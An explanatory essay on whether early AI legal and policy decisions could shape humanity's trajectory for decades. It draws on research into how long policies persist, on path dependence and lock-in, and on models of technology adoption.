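# How legal and policy decisions about AI could shape humanity's long-run path

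## The claim and the steps it rests on

AI governance means trying to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, policies and institutions. Most of its rules are new or still in draft. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and US politicians still disagree about how far the states may regulate AI. Some researchers think that choices made this early could matter for a very long time, and that research to inform them is therefore urgent.

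Christoph Winter teaches law at the University of Cambridge and directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. In LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, published in May 2026, he wrote that the legal and policy decisions of the coming years "will plausibly shape humanity's trajectory for decades to come". He added that he believes the institute's work "is only becoming more urgent".

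Both remarks come from a director's letter that closes by thanking donors, and Winter does not argue for them at length there. He does describe the circumstances he has in mind, in which policymakers who act too early may stifle innovation and those who act too late may lose control. Public oversight bodies are also small. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs on roughly $10 million a year, about a twentieth of the pay package Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher.

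### What Winter commits himself to

"Plausibly" makes this a claim about likelihood. Winter gives no probability, and one AI law that was soon forgotten would not refute him; a critic would have to show that lasting effects are too unlikely to plan for. "Shape" is weaker than "determine", so the claim allows that war, economic growth and the technology itself could matter as much or more. "The coming years" has no end date. Winter does not mention AI in the sentence, but the rest of the letter makes clear that he means AI law. He also does not say that the effects will be good, and a bad statute can shape the future as much as a good one.

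The phrase "humanity's trajectory" is the strongest part of Winter's claim. A trajectory is the course of a society over a long period, including who holds power, which values and institutions prevail, and how well people live. A law that moved profits between a few software companies for thirty years would last long enough but would not change that course. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a curve with time on the horizontal axis and the value of humanity's situation at each moment on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the area between an old curve and a new one is the value of changing course. (The method suits only people who accept that value can be roughly quantified and added up across time.) In these terms, Winter says the curves for different outcomes of the decisions would plausibly stay apart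 for decades.

"Legal and policy decisions" takes in a good deal more than statutes:

| Kind of decision | Who makes it | A question about AI that it might settle |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | What duties fall on the companies that build the most capable models |
| Court ruling | Judges, in a dispute between parties | Whether a company must pay for harm that its AI system did |
| Agency rule | A regulator, using powers that a statute gives it | What a developer's safety report has to contain |
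| Executive order | A president, directing the government's own officials | Whether federal lawyers should challenge state AI laws |
| Treaty | Two or more states | Which military uses of AI the parties give up |
| Procurement term | A public body, as a buyer | What an AI product must refuse to do if an army is to purchase it |
| Voluntary accord | Companies, often together with a government | Which tests the signatories run before they release a model |

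A voluntary text can matter more than the word "voluntary" suggests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not bind anyone who has not signed it, but as LawAI notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, and the code sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Declining to act also counts as a decision. When members of the US Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, approving it or rejecting it would have been a choice about AI policy.

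### Decades, centuries or for good

Winter's claim concerns effects over decades. Others argue that decisions about AI could matter for centuries, and some think they could permanently settle parts of the future.

Path dependence means that earlier events change which later outcomes are likely or affordable. Suppose a legislature decides that its AI law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers plan their models around that threshold, auditors build a business on it and other countries copy it. Ten years later, somebody proposes a better test, but switching to it would cost all of them money. The legislature can still change the rule, but is now less likely to. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and his LawAI colleague Charlie Bullock write that regulatory regimes tend to be "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". This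 is one of their reasons for telling governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build up the ability to regulate later.

Lock-in is the extreme case of path dependence, in which a feature of the world becomes nearly impossible to change. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay about the danger of lock-in through AI, uses the word for features that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that the powerful people who keep a society the same could always change their minds, and that it stays the same because they never do. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. This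 makes lock-in a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary between it and ordinary path dependence.

MacAskill defends something close to the permanent version of the claim. He thinks that, partly because of AI, events within our lifetimes could have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence. Winter's earlier work also looked further ahead than his 2026 sentence. LawAI began in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project. In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter said the project focused on protecting future generations and on longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority.

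How long an effect is supposed to last affects which evidence is relevant. A law that stayed in force for seventy years is good evidence that legal decisions can matter for decades, but almost no evidence that they can matter permanently. Conversely, a proof that nobody can steer the world a million years ahead would not weaken Winter's claim.

### The argument in five premises

Winter does not set out his reasoning in steps. Reconstructed, the argument that research on AI law is urgent needs five premises:

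1. Governments, courts and companies will soon make important legal and policy decisions about AI.
2. Those decisions could go either way, and the same result would not simply arrive by another route.
3. Their effects will last for decades.
4. While they last, the effects will be large on the scale of humanity as a whole.
5. Research can improve the decisions, and can do so in time.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply the claim about humanity's trajectory. The remark about urgency also needs premise 5, because a person could agree that the decisions will matter enormously and still expect politicians to ignore legal scholars.

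The claim includes the words "in time" because people can influence a decision only during its policy window, the period when it is on the agenda and its outcome can still change. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, a page about the institute's work and principles, says that such windows "open and close without warning", so the institute starts on some subjects before they become fashionable. Winter and Bullock add that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that begins only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

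### Persistence, contingency and significance

The premises about alternatives, duration and size correspond to three quantities that MacAskill used in *What We Owe the Future* to judge the long-run importance of events. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines them exactly. The definitions apply to a feature of the world, such as a law or a custom, and an event that brings it about or prolongs it.

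- **Persistence** is how long the feature lasts, given that the event happens. Call this T.
- **Contingency** is the share of that time which depends on the event: ΔT/T, where ΔT is the extra time. It equals 1 if the feature would never have existed otherwise, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long it lasts.
- **Significance** is the value gained or lost per unit of extra time: ΔV/ΔT, where ΔV is the change in total value.

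When the three are multiplied, T and ΔT cancel and the change in value remains:

ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

In an invented example, a parliament passes a bill requiring outside audits of AI models, and the law stays in force for 40 years. Had the bill failed, a later government would have passed the same law ten years later, and it would have lapsed on the same date. The law's persistence is 40 years, but only ten of those years depend on the vote, so its contingency is one quarter. If the audits improve the world by 5 units a year, the vote was worth 5 × 40 × ¼, or 50 units. If a rival bill would have passed only six months later, contingency drops to one eightieth and the vote was worth 2.5 units, although the law is just as good and lasts just as long.

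The value of a feature can change from year to year. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. The feature is present in all four periods if the event happens, but only in periods two and three if it doesn't. Persistence is 4, and contingency is one half because the event adds two of the four periods. Significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. The product of the three is 9, of which 8 comes from the last period. If the stakes of AI policy grow as the technology develops, the later years of a law may also matter more than its early ones.

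Under uncertainty, the product of three averages usually differs from the average of the products. For example, a rule that nobody would otherwise have adopted might face two equally likely futures. If AI advances quickly, the rule lasts 50 years and is worth 10 units a year. If AI stalls, it lasts 2 years and is worth 1 unit a year. The expected value is half of 500 plus half of 2, which is 251 units. Multiplying the average duration (26 years) by the average yearly value (5.5 units) gives 143. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by working from expected totals. They would divide the expected gain of 251 units by the expected extra time of 26 years, and put significance at about 9.7 units a year.

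The quantities are multiplied together, so if any of them is near zero, the product is too, unless another is enormous. People who reason about millions of years can accept a tiny contingency because a vast persistence makes up for it. Winter claims a persistence of only decades, so he needs all three quantities to be reasonably large.

Winter's modesty about time also protects his claim from an objection about the end of slavery. MacAskill argues in his book that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. Plant (2023), in a review of the book titled *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds this hard to believe. In other rights movements many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time, so he suspects that any one group makes a difference of only decades. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, he writes, that would be "disappointingly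 short-term" as evidence that anyone can influence the next million years. But an event that changes the lives of millions of people for 300 years, or for 30, is exactly what Winter has in mind. Plant's objection, if sound, weakens the claim of permanence but doesn't affect the claim about decades.

The premise about research is separate from the product. MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of extra work on a problem by multiplying the importance of progress by the progress that the extra work achieves, and the premise concerns the second factor. A study that no legislator, judge or official ever uses achieves no progress, so it has no value through this channel, however long the statute lasts.

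### Transformative AI

Most laws do not alter the course of humanity. The thought that AI laws might do so rests largely on a forecast about the technology, which LawAI's staff express with the term transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the term in a blog post ten years ago as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed test. AI would count as transformative if it met any one of these conditions:

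- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It could do, at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of total wages.
- It was itself the main driver of such a change, for example as a means of surveillance or as an autonomous weapon.

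The concept is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that excelled at designing experiments but was poor at nearly everything else could still transform the world.

Even so, the term remains loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, finds it "far from obvious" what it would mean for advances in AI to set off change comparable to the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across Karnofsky's definition misunderstand it.

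Winter and Bullock adopt the definition and assume a real possibility that such AI will arrive within ten years, leaving others to defend that assumption. Transformative AI has enormous effects by definition, but that doesn't mean laws about it would too. The technology would have to arrive, and the law would have to affect how the change goes.

### An earlier version of the argument

Before Winter, Charlotte Stix, then a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made a similar case about institutions. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) appeared a few months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, when governments were moving from ethical principles towards binding rules. Stix expected governments to need new bodies to test, certify and inspect AI systems. She thought the bodies created in the following few years would be especially critical, because governments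 would rely on them to understand AI and act on it.

Stix conceded that this would be no great worry if experts could foresee how AI would develop, since governments could then design the right institutions in advance, but the experts disagreed. Institutions are hard to change once they exist, and when something unexpected happens, governments often use existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than making new ones. An early institution could therefore "constrain or catalyse" whatever came later. She expected a decision not to create a new institution to have the same kind of lasting effects.

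Her running example was a single European agency for AI. She thought there was a fair chance of one within ten years, which made it likely enough to be worth planning for and far enough off that people could still influence its design. They would have to decide its purpose, its geography (who belongs to it and how far its jurisdiction reaches) and its capacity (its staff and infrastructure).

Four of the five premises are recognisable here: decisions are near, they could go either way, they last, and careful study can improve them. Stix was more cautious than Winter about the size of the effects. She wrote about how well government measures would work and how the field of AI governance would develop, not about the course of humanity. Her conclusion leads to his only if we add that whether governments succeed or fail in handling AI will change how people in general live for decades.

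## How long laws last, and why they stay in place

Stix expected early AI institutions to last because governments find institutions hard to change. AI law is too new to test this, since even the EU's AI Act has been in force for little more than two years. The evidence has to come from older policy areas, where researchers can look up what happened to a law decades after it passed.

A law's age is a poor guide to how much the vote mattered, because the same law might have passed a few years later anyway. Survival is the time that a law stays in force. From here on, persistence means only the extra time that depends on the decision, which MacAskill and colleagues write as ΔT. (Their own "persistence" is the survival time, T.)

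A legislature's refusal to pass a law can also last. If a legislature had voted down a ban on child labour in 1912 and nobody had proposed it again until 1950, the refusal would have mattered for 38 years.

A law's survival is easy to measure from archives, which show when it began and ended. Measuring its persistence is much harder because that requires estimating what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

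### Close votes as a natural experiment

Zach Freitas-Groff found a way around this problem while finishing a doctorate in economics at Stanford. In the abstract of his paper, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Persistence in policy* (2023), he claims to offer the first systematic evidence of how persistent policy choices are.

Freitas-Groff looked at US state referendums that ended within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, which is usually 50%. He chose close votes because proposals that pass tend to be popular, and popular proposals often become law eventually anyway, so comparing every proposal that passed with every one that failed would not have revealed much about the effect of passing. He assembled the legal history of more than 800 policies that states had voted on in these close referendums since 1900, and checked at later dates whether each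 policy, or some version of it, was in operation.

Suppose one state approves a measure with 50.4% of the vote and another rejects a similar measure with 49.6%. Bad weather on polling day could account for the difference. Which of these close measures become law is almost a matter of chance, so those that narrowly pass and those that narrowly fail should, on average, be alike in every other respect. Economists call a comparison of the two groups a regression discontinuity design. The researcher plots whether the policy is in force later against the share of the vote, fits a line on each side of the 50% threshold, and measures the jump between the two lines at that point. If only popularity mattered, the plot would rise smoothly. A sudden jump at 50% must come from passing the measure, provided that campaigners cannot fine-tune the result and nothing else changes at exactly that point.

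Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points, whether measured 20, 40 or 100 years later. At 100 years, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, against just under 40% of the narrowly failed ones. Many of the failed measures became law in the first few years or decades after their defeat, after which the gap almost stopped narrowing.

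The hundred-year figure needs some care because it rests on the oldest votes in the collection. In a paper from 2023, only measures from 1923 or earlier can have a hundred-year record. The results at 20 and 40 years draw on votes from far more of the century and matter most for a claim about decades. Freitas-Groff also collected data on US congressional legislation and on referendums in other countries, and used existing data on state legislation. These samples are smaller and cover shorter periods, but they show a similar pattern.

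### From a percentage gap to years

Of 100 measures that narrowly passed, almost 80 are in force a century later, and about 20 are not. Almost 40 of those still in force would probably be in force by then even if they had lost, so about 40 are in force because they passed. If the gap between measures that passed and measures that lost were 40 percentage points throughout the century, passing a measure would keep the policy in force for an average of 40 more years (0.40 × 100).

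That estimate is low. The gap is close to 100 points immediately after the vote, because one group of measures has become law and the other hasn't, and Freitas-Groff puts its half-life at about 50 years. Drawing straight lines between gaps of 100 points at the start, 50 points at year 50 and 40 points at year 100 gives about 60 extra policy-years in the first century. Freitas-Groff thinks the true average is probably at least 100 years, because the gap closes so slowly after the first few decades, though some of those years lie beyond the period anyone has observed.

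Charity evaluators had usually assumed that a successful campaign brought a policy forward by about five years. One report on animal-welfare ballot initiatives assumed four years for each initiative. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated with great uncertainty that the Clean Air Task Force had brought forward regulation of US coal plants by 18 months. Freitas-Groff thinks the usual assumption is too low by more than a factor of ten.

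The comparison is a little unfair to the evaluators, because someone who picks five years may be roughly allowing for benefits that fade and for industries that would have changed their practices without a law. Freitas-Groff measured whether small cages were legally banned, not how many hens lived in them because there was no ban. He has accepted that considerations like these might justify using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 his results suggest, but not five or ten.

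Even his lowest figure would be enough to support Winter's claim about decades if AI laws persist the way state referendums do. There are several reasons to think they might not.

### Votes that were not close

Regression discontinuity estimates the effects of measures that narrowly pass or fail, but most laws are not decided by narrow margins. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) examines this problem for referendums on school spending. Narrow approvals raised local house prices, but the size and direction of the effect might be different where the vote was lopsided, because those districts may differ systematically from evenly split ones.

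Estimates from close votes probably overstate persistence for very popular measures, because such a measure would have a good chance of passing later if it failed. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, persistence after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support, so a gap of 40 points would become one of 30. He also looked at states that require a supermajority, where a close vote can mean 60% in favour. The results were similar, though there were hints that defeated measures were more likely to pass in the following decade.

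The estimated long-run effect of passing an AI bill should therefore be lower if the bill passes by a wide margin, though only modestly so on Freitas-Groff's figures. Even if passage raised the chance of the policy being in force by only 30 percentage points throughout the century, it would add about 30 policy-years. The true figure should be higher because the difference starts out much larger.

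The 40-point gap can also understate a campaign's effect, because it measures the effect of getting a measure passed once it is already on the ballot. If such a measure fails, its backers may try again, and their later successes shrink the gap. Adding a measure that nobody else would ever have put on the ballot has a larger effect, about 60 points by Freitas-Groff's estimate. This estimate assumes that passing has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one, which he calls a fairly strong assumption. The larger figure suits neglected subjects, but it suits AI policy less well where several organisations are already pressing for the same rule, because if one gives up, another will probably carry on.

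### What happens after a defeat

Freitas-Groff's results imply that nearly four in ten narrowly defeated policies are in force a century later. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) looked more closely at how supporters recover from a defeat. They studied 1,640 referendums that 1,031 US municipalities held between 1988 and 2012 on paying to preserve open land. For each referendum, they counted how many more the same municipality held and passed over the following years. Park Ridge in New Jersey, for example, voted in 2003, 2009, 2010 and 2012, so it held two more votes within three years of its 2009 vote.

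Within five years, municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure held an average of 0.47 more referendums than those that narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of the places that reject a measure try again, and more than a quarter succeed. Where the first measure had failed by less than ten points, the margin at the next vote was about 11 points more favourable on average. The researchers could not tell whether people had grown used to the idea or whether support had returned to its normal level after an unusually low result.

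The 0.47 is a difference between two groups, so part of it may arise because places where the first vote passed already had their money and held fewer votes afterward. It is also unclear from the records whether a second vote concerned the same piece of land. On average, conservation funding in places where the first vote failed never reached the level in places where it passed.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. A good share of narrowly defeated measures pass within five years, but Freitas-Groff finds that the share of defeated policies in force levels off at less than half over a hundred years. Land preservation is an imperfect model for regulation, though, because there is little left to repeal once a town has bought the land.

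The evidence on second attempts is a reason to expect AI laws to persist somewhat less. Many AI rules pass through legislatures, where trying again is easier because a legislator can reintroduce a bill without asking a whole electorate to vote again. Gill and colleagues note that bills rarely pass in the year they are introduced, and that their sponsors regularly bring them back until a policy window opens.

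### Programmes, agencies and constitutions

Studies of the US federal government find less stability. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examines the 2,059 domestic programmes that Congress enacted between 1971 and 2003. It finds that Congress often restructures or ends programmes, contrary to the common belief that they never die.

Whether a programme survived depended a good deal on who held power. According to *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election*, a summary of the study on the political science blog Good Authority, the chance that Congress would end a programme doubled when the party that enacted it lost 10% of its seats across the two chambers. When that party gained 10%, the chance fell by 80%.

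Programmes are most at risk in their early years. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik described the finding as a four to five per cent chance each year, during the first decade, that a programme will be transformed or ended. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes would survive their first ten years intact.

Freitas-Groff found almost 80% of policies still in force after a hundred years, and most of the difference between that finding and this one probably comes from what each study counts. If Congress merges two training schemes and renames the result, Berry and colleagues record a change, while Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in place if some version of it is in operation. Programmes also need regular funding, whereas a prohibition stays in force at little cost until somebody repeals it. The death rate of programmes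 measures their survival, not whether Congress would have created a similar programme a few years later.

Even an expiry date may not end a programme. Congress usually authorises programmes for between one and ten years, after which it is supposed to review them before funding them again. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, counted 457 expired programmes in *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*, and found that nearly half a trillion dollars went to expired programmes in a single year. If an AI statute with a sunset clause (a date on which it lapses) mainly funds programmes, they could also continue after that date. A sunset clause on a prohibition or a reporting duty should work better, because the rule stops binding anyone on that date unless legislators vote to renew it.

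*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk of termination for US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 does not simply fall with age. The paper was testing an old rule of thumb from the economist Anthony Downs, that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Their explanation is that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it to want to, so a new agency is safer while they find out what it does. The same model predicts that, if closing an agency is expensive, politicians will be least inclined to close one when the deficit is high.

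On this account, a new AI safety office faces its main test after its first two years, when politicians have seen enough of its work to form a view.

How long a measure lasts also depends on its legal form. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* finds that programmes Congress delivers through the tax code are less durable than ordinary spending programmes, and that the difference grows over time. This evidence suggests that government support for AI safety research would last longer as a grant programme than as a tax credit.

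Executive orders generally last a long time, even though any president can revoke an earlier president's order with a signature. President Trump did so in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. But Freitas-Groff points to research which found that presidents repeal executive orders even less often than governments repeal the policies in his own data. He adds that this doesn't show how much any particular order mattered, because another president might have issued a similar one.

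National constitutions are often short-lived, even though their drafters make them hard to change. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the written constitutions of independent states since 1789, and estimated that half of them end within 19 years. (Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation would bind the next.) The United States constitution is an extreme exception. Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, because a country that can amend its constitution has less need to replace it. They also found that constitutions last longer when more groups took part in making them and when they go into more detail.

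Coups, revolutions and independence movements end many constitutions, but they seldom end all of a country's ordinary laws. The short median life of constitutions is therefore weak evidence that ordinary laws are short-lived. It does count against the idea that making a rule difficult to change will make it permanent. In most countries and periods, constitutions have lasted about a generation, which is a reason to doubt that writing a principle about AI into one would fix it permanently.

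### Declining attention

Freitas-Groff tested several explanations for the persistence he found. The one that best fits his evidence is that people stop paying attention.

A measure usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is higher than normal. Campaigners have collected signatures or lobbied a legislature, newspapers have covered the argument, and opponents have organised. After the vote, interest falls back towards its normal level, which for most subjects is close to zero. Reversing the result would require somebody to raise interest again, and usually nobody does, so the policy remains adopted or rejected whatever voters currently think of it. In one model, persistence depends on this rise and fall in interest. Small numbers of people have great influence through their decisions about whether to pursue a change.

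If this explanation is right, policies that attract interest outside the campaign season should persist less. Freitas-Groff found that measures did persist less if they affected more people directly, or if they had received more news coverage before the election cycle began.

He also looked for other explanations:

- **Unimportant policies.** People might leave a policy alone because it does nothing. But persistence was no higher for measures that he judged minor on a five-point scale, or for those that officials expected to have little effect on the budget.
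- **Changed minds.** Voters might come to like a policy once they have lived with it. He found no evidence that they change their views in response.
- **Self-created support.** A policy might produce a group of beneficiaries who then defend it. He found no evidence of support growing in this way either.
- **Dead letters.** Obsolete laws might sit on the books because nobody bothers to remove them. When he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect got larger, because states often do strike such laws out.

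According to Stanford IRISS's fellowship profile *Zach Freitas-Groff*, his findings imply that many policies are out of line with social welfare. If the public stops paying attention to a bad AI law, the law may last as long as a good one.

### Veto points, constituencies and precedent

Older theories in political science attribute the persistence of laws to institutions and interests. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argues that laws are harder to change when more people or bodies must agree to the change, and when their preferences are further apart. In the United States, these veto players include the House, the Senate and the president, though Congress can override the president's veto.

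Suppose the strictness of an AI law is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the present law is at 5. One chamber of the legislature would most like 7 and the other 9. Both prefer 7 to the present law, so they can agree to tighten it. But if the president's ideal is 4, he will veto any tightening because it moves the law further from what he wants. Both chambers would oppose any loosening, so the law stays at 5, although none of the three would have chosen it.

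Veto players, the people or institutions whose agreement is needed to change a law, make existing policy harder to change, even when that policy is to have no law. A political system with many of them will probably be slow both to adopt AI rules and to repeal them. Early decisions would therefore last longer, whether they turned out well or badly.

Freitas-Groff's data give only limited support to the theory that procedural obstacles keep policies in place. If these obstacles were the main cause, persistence should be greater in states where getting a measure on the ballot is harder, but he saw little difference. States that require supermajorities did repeal policies slightly less often, though the estimate is noisy. Ballot access is only one kind of obstacle, however, and a national system with two chambers and a president has others that a referendum avoids.

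Paul Pierson's theory concerns what people do once a policy exists. In a 2000 article on increasing returns in politics, he borrowed from economics the idea that each step along a path can make the next step in the same direction more attractive. This tends to happen where starting up is expensive, and where people get better at something by doing it, gain from doing what others do, and adapt to what they expect others to do. Pierson argued that politics is especially prone to this process because it has nothing like market competition to weed out mistakes quickly, and because groups that gain power can use it to change the rules in their own favour.

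AI regulation could easily work like this. If a law required outside audits of the most capable models, audit firms would hire staff and develop methods, and would then have a business to protect. A frontier developer that had opposed the law would have to build a reporting system and a compliance department. Repeal would save the developer the running costs, but it would not recover what it had already spent, and competitors could enter the market without spending anything on compliance, so the developer might end up defending the law.

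Freitas-Groff did not find that policies create their own support, which counts against Pierson's mechanism as a general explanation of why policies last. This is weaker evidence against the mechanism in AI law, because his result is an average over measures on many subjects, and he has too few observations of any single kind of policy to rule out a different pattern for that kind. A rule that makes a few rich companies reorganise their work is more likely to create supporters than a typical state ballot measure. But no one has yet shown that AI rules do so, and companies might equally spend their money on getting the rule removed.

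When a higher court in a common-law country interprets a statute, lower courts have to follow that precedent, and the higher court itself will usually hesitate to overturn it. Suppose a court rules that a chatbot's output counts as a product, so that the law on defective products applies. Lawyers and insurers then base their advice and prices on the ruling, and later judges extend it to new cases. A legislature can overturn the interpretation only by passing a new law, which veto players can block. If the ruling interprets a constitution, ordinary legislation can't overturn it.

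Rulings of this kind don't need continuing public support. The dispute may involve two parties that few people have heard of, and the ruling stands unless someone challenges it. Courts will have to apply old concepts to AI systems before legislatures have supplied better ones, so some of the most persistent decisions about AI may be judgments that received very little attention.

### How attention changes the forecast for AI law

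AI is a highly salient subject that legislators, companies, unions and newspapers argue about constantly. If Freitas-Groff is right about why laws persist, AI laws should persist less than the average state referendum. He describes the effect of salience in his data as real but not hugely dramatic.

It could be larger for AI. His explanation relies on interest falling after the vote. That is a safe assumption for most subjects, but AI technology keeps changing, and each new capability or accident gives people a reason to reopen the argument. The losing side would then get repeated chances to undo a law, or to pass one that had failed. If the parties also divided over AI, the seat losses that Berry and colleagues measured would put each party's AI programmes at risk whenever the other gained seats. A single federal statute that displaced state AI laws could also end many of them at once.

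The kind of rule also matters. A state either has the death penalty or doesn't, but an AI law has many terms that can be adjusted, such as the size of model it covers, how many days a company has to report an accident, and the maximum fine. Freitas-Groff found signs of lower persistence where there was more room to negotiate. In his case studies of Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw something similar with taxes. If a weaker version counts as the same policy, the difference between passing and failing might largely disappear over time.

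Whether a later, weaker law should count as the same policy depends on what is being studied. When the details of a rule can vary, a yes-or-no measure can understate how much of a vote's effect lasts. Suppose a bill requiring audits of ten companies fails by one vote, and its failure leads to a later law covering only two. A study that checks only whether an audit law exists would show no lasting effect from the first vote, even though eight companies escape audits because of it.

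Loose substitutes cause the opposite error. A legislature that rejects an audit law might impose strict liability for accidents instead, and liability might push companies to commission audits anyway. The audit law would stay off the books for decades, but its absence would change little. Freitas-Groff suspects such substitution is rare. It should be much easier for some subjects than for others, so if it were common, persistence should vary by subject, and it hardly did. He still regards substitution as a weakness of his method. The worry is more serious for AI policy, where safety rules, liability, procurement terms and export controls can serve overlapping aims.

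Attention is also uneven within a single law. Public debate over an AI bill tends to focus on one or two features, such as the size of the fines or whether small companies are exempt. Few people outside the industry read the list of what an incident report must contain, the clause that decides which agency writes the technical standards, or the definition of a covered model, which determines which systems the law reaches. If policies last because they are neglected, these provisions are the most likely to stay as drafted, and they could well outlast the features that drew months of debate. They may also remain in force after the technology has made them pointless.

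## Whether early law steered earlier technologies

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 has outlived its purpose. Electronics companies had developed digital tape recorders that copied music without loss of quality, and record companies feared that people would make thousands of free copies from one purchased album. Songwriters sued Sony in 1990, but Congress enacted a compromise the industries had negotiated rather than leaving the dispute to the courts. Makers of digital audio recorders had to build in a system that allowed copies of an original but not copies of copies, and to pay a 2% royalty on the machines. Makers of blank tapes and discs paid 3%. In exchange, nobody could sue consumers for copying music at home for their own use.

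Few households bought the recorders. By the end of the 1990s people were copying music on ordinary computers, which Congress had deliberately kept out of the Act. Record companies tried to apply the Act to the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover it because it took its files from a computer's hard drive. In 2020 another appeals court ruled similarly on car stereos that copy CDs to a hard drive. The Act did nothing to prevent US revenue from recorded music from roughly halving between 1999 and the mid-2010s.

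A broader definition might not have helped, since file-sharing also spread in several European countries that charged levies on CD burners and later on computers. The Act is still in force after more than thirty years, but it has almost no significance.

### When an early push matters

Some technologies are easier to steer than others. The increasing returns that Pierson saw in politics also occur in technology, where each new user can make a product more attractive to the next. An urn of coloured balls illustrates why timing matters in such cases.

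An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, which represent two rival technologies. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Each draw represents a customer, who is more likely to pick the technology that already has more users. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red next is two thirds. After a second red, it is three quarters. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles. It can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the early draws largely decide where.

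Now suppose a government favours red and adds one extra red ball. In this urn, the expected future share of red always equals its present share, so adding the ball before the first draw raises the expected long-run share from 50% to about 67%. If the government waits until the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the same ball raises the expected share only to about 50.5%, which is about 1/34 of the early increase.

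The economist Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used a simple model to show that competition can also end with one technology driving out the other. People replace their old equipment one at a time, and each picks the new technology with the highest payoff at that moment. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, presents one of Arthur's later numerical examples. Technology A has a payoff of 10 for its first adopter, plus 0.1 for each previous adoption. Technology B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 0.3 with each adoption. Everyone therefore chooses A, and its payoff reaches 19 after 90 adoptions. B's payoff would have reached 31 by then if everyone had chosen it instead.

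A government that foresaw this could subsidise B. If it started at the outset, it would have to pay the first adopter 6 units, the second 5.7, and so on up to the twentieth, for a total of 63 units. After that, people would adopt B without a subsidy. If the government waited until A had 90 adoptions, it would have to pay 50 adopters a total of about 383 units.

Arthur concluded that a government that clearly favours one technology should steer adoption toward it at the start, but warned that governments often can't tell which technology will turn out best. Where returns diminish, so that a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, he thought timing mattered little. In a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he added that lock-in can get worse when people choose partly by guessing what others will choose.

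*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the idea famous with the example of the typewriter keyboard. According to Puffert's summary, David argued that typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. David named three conditions that together hold such a choice in place: the parts of a system must fit together, the benefits grow with wider use, and people cannot easily recover what they have invested.

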